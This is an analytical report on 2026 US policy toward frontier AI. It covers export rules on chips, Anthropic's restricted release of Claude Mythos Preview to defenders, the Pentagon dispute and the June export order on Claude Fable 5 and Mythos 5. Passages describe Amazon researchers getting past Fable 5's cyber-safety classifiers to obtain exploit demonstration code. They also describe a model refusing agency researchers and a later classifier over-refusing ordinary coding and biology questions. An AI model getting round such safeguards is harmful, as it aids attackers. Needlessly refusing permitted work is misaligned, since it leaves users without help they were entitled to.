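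By then one attempt at repeal had failed. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. In its agenda, BIS had promised to repeal parts of the old framework and make it easier to deploy American AI abroad. The second aim later became a separate policy. Meanwhile, companies had to decide how closely to follow a law that nobody enforced, which the law firm Pillsbury describes as a matter of weighing risks.

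BIS formally repealed the 2025 rule in November 2026, as part of an interim final rule on remote access to chips. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) confirms that BIS removed the country tiers, the controls on model weights and the related exceptions. Category 4E091 had been law for 22 months, and no developer had to obtain a licence under it.

### Controlling chips instead of models

The November 2026 rule applies to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad because they cannot import them. BIS says officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, so that limits on renting would match limits on shipping.

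A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 760 H100s) to a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS adds up linked sites, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by splitting a customer's work between buildings. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the limit also applies when a customer from elsewhere trains or provides models for a Chinese company. If an operator will not tell its supplier who its customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, need a licence regardless of the customer, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States.

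760 H100s would need about four years to perform 10^26 operations even at their full rated speed, which no real training run reaches. The limit is therefore far too low for training a frontier model in a reasonable time. It also restricts smaller training runs and serving models to large numbers of users.

4E091 would have restricted exports of American model weights, but even if BIS had enforced it perfectly, Chinese engineers could still have trained their own models on rented American chips. The new rule makes that harder by controlling computing power, but it does not put a listed control on American weights. To stop their export, the government now needs another instrument, such as an order to an individual company.

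Computing power is also easier to take back, because a data centre can end a tenant's access the same day, whereas a copied model stays with whoever copied it. But counting chips doesn't show what they are used for. BIS tried to exempt computing used only to recommend products or posts, but Katten points out that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exemption by requiring a licence after 90 days. And a company that already has a model's weights needs much less computing to run the model than its developer needed to train it.

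Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS has promised to judge applications case by case, but according to Legal 500, BIS has not said what criteria it will use or what happens to a data centre whose application is still pending at the deadline.

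## Claude Mythos Preview: access for defenders and government agencies first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. The 2025 rule on model weights was not being enforced, and Anthropic decided on its own to withhold the model, citing no legal duty to do so. Government pressure came afterwards, when officials sought the model for their own agencies and objected to Anthropic's plan to share it with more companies.

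### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic gave its reasons in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It had found that Mythos Preview was better than all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks, and it expected such abilities to spread before long, perhaps to people who would be less careful with them. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another flaw was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to give an ordinary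 user complete control of a machine.

Anthropic shared the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. All participants could use the model to search their own code and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to report on the results within 90 days. It hoped to release models of this class to everyone eventually, after testing stronger safeguards on a less dangerous model.

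On the day of the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison accepted the case for a delay in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier did not accept it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Outside evidence suggests that the model was unusually capable. UK AISI found that it was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step attacks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model. But AISI's test measured attacks rather than searches for flaws, and Mozilla compared two Anthropic models, so neither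 result fully refutes Schneier's claim.

### A supplier the Pentagon had blacklisted

When officials began asking for Mythos, the government was in a legal fight with Anthropic, the company that made it. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a brief for Congress by Harris and Cho, describes how the dispute began. In July 2025, Anthropic and three other AI companies signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Pentagon later insisted on using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic asked to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, for which it thought current models were too unreliable.

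On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The government normally reserves this label for firms tied to foreign adversaries. It lets the Pentagon bar a company's products from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it.

Seven weeks later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, held talks at the White House that both sides called productive. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the administration was seeking wider access to the model. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that federal agencies were testing it by the end of April. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* lists the National Security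 Agency (NSA) among the organisations with access. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so if this is right, part of the department had access to a model from a company the department had officially declared a risk.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, defended the distinction in May by calling Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling, because the model could find and patch flaws. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, gave Axios a less flattering explanation, saying that when one agency makes policy through its own contract, others look for exemptions because they do not want to be bound by a negotiation that the Pentagon failed to conclude.

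Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company challenged the two designations in separate courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, ruled that one was unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says that the majority did not require proof of hostile intent. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, since the model had already refused to answer researchers at one agency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic had since resolved such refusals. The majority's reasoning could apply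 to any developer whose model sometimes declines a request, which gives the Pentagon considerable leverage over companies that want its business.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Seventeen former senior officials filed in support, arguing that the Pentagon had made its decision before finding reasons for it. They cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos to show what the government might lose by excluding the company (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government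 in three major cases since 2018. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays the interview, also reports his statement that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

### The White House objects to wider access

In late April Anthropic proposed to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which would have raised the total from about 50 organisations to about 120. The White House opposed the plan, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in AFP's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Bloomberg confirmed the objection with an unnamed official, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. At the time, the White House was also exploring an executive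 order to bring Anthropic back into federal use.

One of the officials' two reported worries was security, since every additional organisation brings more accounts that someone could steal or misuse. Around the same time, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos without permission, and Anthropic said it was investigating. The report described use of the model, not theft of its weights, so Anthropic might still be able to cut off the group's access. But it suggested that access was hard to control even when limited to about 50 organisations.

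Officials, including the White House AI adviser David Sacks, also worried about computing capacity. They believed that Anthropic had less of it than its competitors, and that serving 70 more companies might hinder the government's own use. Anthropic had signed new supply deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the extra capacity would take time to arrive. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing additional partners with the government.

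Unlike the security argument, the capacity argument doesn't depend on how dangerous Mythos is and would apply to any scarce service that the government wants for itself. Under this argument, private defenders are rivals for the same machines, even when they run power grids or hospitals. Later events fit Anthropic's reply better than the officials' fear. The company still had about 50 partners on 22 May, but on 2 June it added 150 organisations, more than twice as many as it had proposed in April, though it may have obtained more computing capacity in the meantime. Whether a shortage influenced its original decision to withhold the model is a separate question about its commercial motives.

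The objection therefore seems to have delayed the expansion by about five weeks. Anthropic had said in May that it would choose new partners together with the American and allied governments, so officials had probably dropped their opposition by June. The episode shows how much an informal objection can achieve when a company is also trying to settle a dispute with the government. It also shows the awkwardness of the government's demands, since the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on its own use of Claude while the White House wanted tighter limits on everyone else's use of Mythos.

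### How defence-only access works

The June expansion added organisations from the power, water, healthcare and communications sectors. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a publicly available version of its newer Mythos-class model that blocked cybersecurity work useful to both attackers and defenders. The full version, Claude Mythos 5, stayed restricted.

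Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (21 August 2026) describes a way to share the abilities of a restricted model without giving people the model itself. Customers use a security product that runs Mythos 5 in the background and returns only a defined result, such as a suggested patch, so they cannot ask the model to write an attack. This removes much of the danger, but a precise description of a flaw in someone else's software would still help an attacker, so Anthropic's own scanning product is meant for code that the customer owns.

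Since 6 October security professionals have been able to apply for direct access in three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out:

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Default limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating intrusions, analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | None |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Organisations | 75 |
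| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 |

An individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must supply its legal name, address and registration number. For the two higher tiers, it must also declare that it carries out background checks and controls outgoing network traffic, and provide evidence of its expertise, such as professional certificates or a client's reference. Anthropic normally keeps records of how members use the models so that it can look for misuse, although some customers are exempt. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion, and it forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion and attacks that destroy data or cause physical damage.

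Anthropic is moving the existing Glasswing members into Specialized Access, the tier with the least restricted version. The company announced its own list of partners in April, but six months later it was reviewing every application for this tier "in collaboration with the US government". It aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days but gives no target date for Specialized Access.

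Anthropic also controls how information about newly found flaws spreads. A person normally checks each finding before Anthropic reports it to the software's maintainers, with a draft patch if it has one. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic promises to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports. By industry convention, the details become public 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner. In the meantime, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash of each finding, a short code computed from the text. Outsiders can later use the hash to check that the company hasn't altered its description, but they cannot judge the flaw while it is secret. Schneier objected to having to take so much on trust.

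OpenAI adopted a similar approach despite having criticised Anthropic's. On 30 April, according to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), it limited a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders under a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. In September, it released its flagship GPT-6 Astra widely, but the public version refused advanced cyber requests. OpenAI said at launch that it would expand access and loosen these safeguards through another programme, Daybreak, while Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Astra's restrictions applied only to cyber uses, whereas in April Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview for every purpose, including ordinary programming and research. With Fable 5, Anthropic moved to the same arrangement as OpenAI.

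### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Giving defenders a head start helps only if they write and install patches before attackers gain the same ability. Suppose Mythos finds a serious flaw on 1 May and the maintainers hear about it that day. Serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average, so the patch would be ready on 15 May. Users would then have about 45 days, until the end of June, to install it before the details become public. The process takes two months even with no waiting between steps, and attackers may not wait for publication, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed.

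Most flaws go unpatched for much longer. Anthropic's May progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 such flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. It had yet to report another 827 that had passed review. Several maintainers said they were short of capacity, and some asked the company to slow down.

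Counts of flaws of all severities in open-source software can be compared over a longer period, from May to November. Coopersmith (2026) passed on the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) published the November figures. Both sets cover all Claude models, not only Mythos Preview.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
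|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Patches as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |
| Reports without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports with a patch doubled, but the number without one nearly tripled. Over these 164 days, Anthropic sent maintainers about 21 reports a day, and the maintainers fixed about three. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. Almost 38,000 candidate flaws were queued behind these reports, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them.

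These figures may make the backlog look worse than it is. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic can miss those patches. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without independent review, so some may be false alarms. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of a set of flaws as high or critical severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent of them.

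Garrity, whose employer VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, also found reason to doubt the patch count. Around the start of September, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger listed only 202 as fixed. A released patch protects only those who install it, and Anthropic acknowledges that its count does not measure installation.

The programme worked far better where the organisation that found a flaw could also fix it. Mozilla patched its 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Business customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on sale, patched more than 2,100 flaws within three weeks of the launch of Anthropic's scanning product. They were repairing their own code, whereas fixes for the open-source flaws usually depended on volunteers. A head start of a few months therefore helps a large software company much more than a small project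 that thousands of other programs rely on.

Giving maintainers more money might have achieved more than searching for more vulnerabilities. Anthropic originally offered $100 million in credits for its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In August it added $35 million for open-source security, again in credits. Credits can pay for a model to draft patches, but someone still has to review and release them. The time available for this was shrinking, because by July even open-weight models were narrowing the gap in cyber capabilities.

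### Defenders left outside

Every restriction of this kind excludes people with legitimate work to do, and security firms without access have to compete with firms that have it. All 11 of Anthropic's outside launch partners were based in the United States, and most were very large companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the two developers as a new centre of power because they help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools.

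Some of the benefits reach outsiders. When Microsoft or Apple repairs an operating system, everyone who installs the update is safer. Starting with the companies whose software is most widely used was therefore a reasonable use of a short head start. But these companies don't repair a water utility's custom control software or correct the settings on a hospital's network. The hospital is also less likely than a large company to have the staff it needs to install updates.

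Giving more people the model to search popular open-source code would add reports to a queue that maintainers already cannot clear. Giving it to organisations that own and can repair their code would produce patches as well. The White House objection in April therefore probably did more harm where it delayed access for companies that could fix their own code than where it delayed companies that would mainly have searched other people's software.

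By October individuals and small teams could get Defense Access, which partly answers the objection. The higher tiers remain harder to enter. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or a published record of finding flaws needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent client work. Allies have gained more access too, since the June expansion reached organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Their access still depends on an American company, and the top tier also requires a review involving the American government.

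## The June 2026 export order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April the White House slowed the spread of Mythos Preview simply by objecting. In June the Commerce Department issued an export order against two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both down worldwide the same evening. The department lifted the order after eighteen days, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

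### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both run on the same model. Anyone could buy access to Fable 5, the filtered version, but only a small group of Project Glasswing partners received Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had doubled the number of people working on its cyber safeguards in the month before the launch. The US government and UK AISI had helped test the safeguards.

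Researchers at Amazon found a way past these safeguards. They got Fable 5 to point out several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use one. Amazon is among Anthropic's largest investors and hosts its models for customers, so it had its own reasons to test them. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to the government. At least five other companies contacted senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to The Decoder, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, called a meeting at the White House.

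The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, who by then co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, wrote that officials asked Dario Amodei to fix the fault or take the model down, and that "Dario refused", according to the Miami Herald. Senior officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate and imposed export controls as a last resort, according to Fortune (2026). A source close to the company, cited in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), denied that Anthropic had refused. Another source told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic argued during the calls that the bypass was relatively simple and that other models could do the same things. Officials could easily have taken that argument for a refusal, so the accounts may conflict less than they seem to.

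Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required the company, until further notice, to obtain an individual licence to export or transfer Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

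Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the order took effect immediately. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company announced that it would switch off both models for every customer. Willison (2026), in a blog post of the same title, reported that a script he had set up to send Fable 5 a greeting every minute stopped getting replies at 9:59 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

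### How much the bypass gave away

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. He did not describe what officials had found. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Cairncross had told Amodei by phone that the National Security Agency had verified the bypass, according to Forecast International, which cites Politico. Sacks went further, writing that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", as quoted in Rozenshtein's account of the dispute.

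Anthropic accepted that the technique worked but denied that it gave an attacker anything new. Fable 5 runs behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block whatever looks like harmful cyber work. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless as well. Someone who gets past part of the filter may therefore reach only harmless material, and Anthropic classes Amazon's technique as a minor bypass of this kind. A more serious bypass would unlock one dangerous task. The most serious kind, which Anthropic calls universal, would unlock a whole class of dangerous tasks, and the company knew of no universal bypass of Fable 5 at the end of June.

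To support this claim, Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws Amazon reported. All eight comparison models named in Anthropic's account could write the one piece of demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that nobody had proposed to restrict.

Many security professionals agreed with the company. On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, sent Lutnick and Cairncross an open letter asking them to lift the order. More than 40 people had signed by that evening, including executives and researchers at Sophos and Nvidia, as Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports. The signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media.

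Stamos explained the difference in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*. Amazon had got Fable 5 to find individual flaws and write a demonstration of each. A user can give Mythos 5 an entire operating system kernel, let it search for hours and then ask for a complete attack that combines several flaws. Amazon did not claim to have got Fable 5 to do that. Stamos added that GPT-5.5 had no comparable filter, so officials were punishing the bypass of a safeguard that competing products lacked.

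Neither source is ideal, since Anthropic was testing other models in its own defence, and Stamos, who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, works for an AI security company, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. But the government has not offered a comparison of its own. The NSA reportedly checked whether the bypass worked, which Anthropic did not dispute, but a working bypass can still be useless to an attacker who has other tools.

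The government's best argument is that if one team could get past Fable 5's filters within days of the launch, another might find a more serious bypass, and officials could not know on a Friday afternoon how soon. Fable 5 has the abilities of Mythos 5, and only training and filters restrict their use. This is a reasonable ground for a short pause of Fable 5, but it does not explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. Partners with access to Mythos 5 were already allowed to use its cyber abilities, so a fault in Fable 5's filters gave them no new ones.

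Some observers suspected that the order was revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it, and Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. A White House official told Axios that the two disputes were unrelated. Two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. Hostility may still have affected how quickly they lost patience with Anthropic.

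### What changed before the models came back

Anthropic's engineers met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June, and Commerce staff led the technical talks, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The next day Stamos complained that Anthropic could not know what would satisfy the government because there was no written standard. He contrasted the order with the Federal Aviation Administration's grounding of a Boeing plane, where Boeing knows which rule the plane broke and what it has to repair.

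Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, returned before the filtered Fable 5, presumably because the government could check a short list of users more easily than a public-facing filter. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to share Mythos 5 with the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as reserving the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure.

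Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and customers around the world could use Fable 5 again on 1 July. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick announced his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". No American law requires a developer to get such approval before selling a model. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on when the remaining Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, would get Mythos 5.

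In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained that coding tasks had become more restricted. It also mentions refusals of basic biology questions.

Requests that the classifier blocks go to Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's test, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws as Fable 5, and Stamos said it would do so without objection. If they are right, the fix mostly means that another Anthropic model does the same work. The classifier would still help if it also made the abilities unique to Fable 5 harder to reach, but Anthropic described it as a response to the specific behaviour in Amazon's report.

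CAISI examined the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the Commerce Department's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had led the commerce secretary to act.

Anthropic also made commitments to the government, some of which continued earlier work:

- For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give designated agencies early access to the model and its safeguards. Its technical staff will work beside the government's testers.
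- It will tell the government about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and let agencies test the repairs.
- It will set up teams for joint research and supply computing power for government tests.
- It will work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the whole industry.

These promises cover much of what the executive order of 2 June asks developers to do voluntarily. Anthropic had supported cooperation before the dispute, so it may have promised little that it did not already want to give. But it made the promises public on the day the government let it sell its main product again.

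The company also proposed a scale for scoring future bypasses, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score depends on how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are correct. The case for the June order would have been weak under this scale, though a government that cared mainly about whether a filter had failed would reject the scale.

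### Whether the law allowed it

Lutnick issued the order as an is-informed letter, relying on two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows the Commerce Department to set interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security.

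The military intelligence rule supports part of the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds that the models' reported attack abilities give the concern about foreign intelligence services a basis in the public record. But the rule covers particular countries, and Lutnick applied it to every foreign person, a use for which the law firm knows of no precedent. The government could reply that a spy can open an account from any country or through someone else. But that is true of almost every online service, and the argument would extend a rule about a few countries to everyone.

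The department may not have followed the procedure required for using the provision on emerging technologies. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency process and public notice that the same section of the statute requires before it treats a technology as emerging. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said is-informed letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. He was describing how BIS handles such letters, which leaves open whether the statute required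 a review.

Commerce also needed a controlled item. Export rules had covered chips and, under the unenforced category 4E091, model weights. Mayer Brown thinks Lutnick may have been the first to treat a model itself as controlled technology. Controlled technology has to be required for some other item, and Lutnick did not name one for Fable 5.

Even if a model is a controlled item, a customer who types a prompt and reads the reply may not have received it. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology. BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly does not necessarily count as a release, and a Fable 5 customer never sees the model's workings.

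The closest comparison is cloud services. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS did not treat remote use of software as an export if the provider did not transfer technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and Mayer Brown notes that they are still on the BIS website. The House apparently shared this understanding, since in January it passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS a power that Lutnick acted as if BIS already had. An agency can change its interpretation of a rule, but BIS did so in a private letter with immediate effect, so Anthropic had no chance to adjust.

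Commerce could still argue that users can copy a model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code even though experts can reverse-engineer it, which weakens that argument. Distillation also takes an enormous number of questions. A rule against it could limit how many questions a customer may ask or forbid using the answers for training, whereas Lutnick's order barred foreigners from asking even one. Officials' stated concern in June was also cyberattacks, not Chinese laboratories copying the model.

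Anthropic might also have invoked the exclusion for published material. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this plausible, since anyone could sign up for Fable 5. The government needs using a model to count as receiving it, because otherwise nothing crossed a border, but on that reading a model sold worldwide looks rather like a published one. The government does have an answer, because the exclusion covers only what people are free to pass on, and a customer of a hosted model has no copy to pass on. The published-material argument does not help with Mythos 5, which was never on general sale.

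Rozenshtein's alternative theory, that a dangerous answer may itself be controlled technology, avoids the problem of release because a user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick restricted the models without naming any particular kind of answer, and most of Fable 5's answers are not sensitive. To justify a complete ban, the government would have to say that the filters could not separate dangerous answers from the rest, a claim that depends on the disputed facts about Amazon's test. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that answers nobody has yet asked for are at most potential technology, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release.

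Sanctions law would not have been an easier route. The Treasury already restricts certain cloud services under its Russia sanctions, but Congress has barred the government from using its sanctions power against "informational materials", which arguably include a model that produces text.

The government's general position has some merit. Loveless points out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export law has always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the sort of dual-use capability it exists to govern. Congress could write that into the statute without much trouble. But the June order relied on rules written for other purposes, and its legal basis was strongest when applied to Anthropic's own foreign engineers, who had the closest contact with the technology and some of whom may work directly with the weights.

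### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic chose to negotiate, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington to have the order set aside. Legion, an American start-up that makes litigation software, had built its platform on Fable 5 and employed people in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion mainly claimed that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the government had exceeded the export control statute. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. It signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

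Legion dropped *Legion Legaltech v. United States* after Anthropic restored access, before a judge could decide any of this. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case had always been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to her firm Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). An order that lasts less than three weeks will usually end before a court can rule on it, so the next company to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty, with penalties if it guesses wrong.

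Kessler used that uncertainty at the July hearing. Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary process. He denied that Commerce had acted because of a phone call and said it had evaluated the risks. But when a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

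Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessment found its risks unacceptable, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic repeated this position on the night of the shutdown. It added that if recalling a product over one narrow bypass became the general standard, every frontier developer would have to stop releasing new models. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet prevent every bypass, and if so, applying the standard consistently would probably have that effect.

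### Sorting a model's users by nationality

Lutnick's order covered both access from abroad and access by foreign persons inside the United States. Anthropic could have blocked most connections from abroad, but a French student in Boston, who counted as a foreign person under the rules, would still have had access. To exclude her, the company would have had to ask every user in the United States for proof of citizenship or permanent residence. Even if willing, it could not have done this in an evening, because it had made Fable 5 available to hundreds of millions of people.

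Business customers present a harder problem because many people use a model without knowing it, through a sales platform or programming tool that sends requests to the developer in the background. Anthropic sees the account of the company that built the tool and may know nothing about the person using it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that such companies may have to control access by their own foreign employees, contractors and affiliates. The law firm says these controls may also have to cover software agents and any other system that automatically routes data to a restricted model. An American business with one Canadian programmer would have to give her separate tools or cut off the model for everyone, as Anthropic did.

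The June order did less damage than it could have because customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, and Stamos pointed out that few had built it into anything essential. He expected a similar order against Opus 4.8 to bring down company systems around the world, since most firms have not prepared and tested a substitute.

Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access during the weeks when the company was working on the repair the government wanted. Lutnick's letter of 26 June let them use Mythos 5 again but did not mention their access to Fable 5. For four days, the order therefore still barred them from Fable 5, even though it had more safeguards than Mythos 5.

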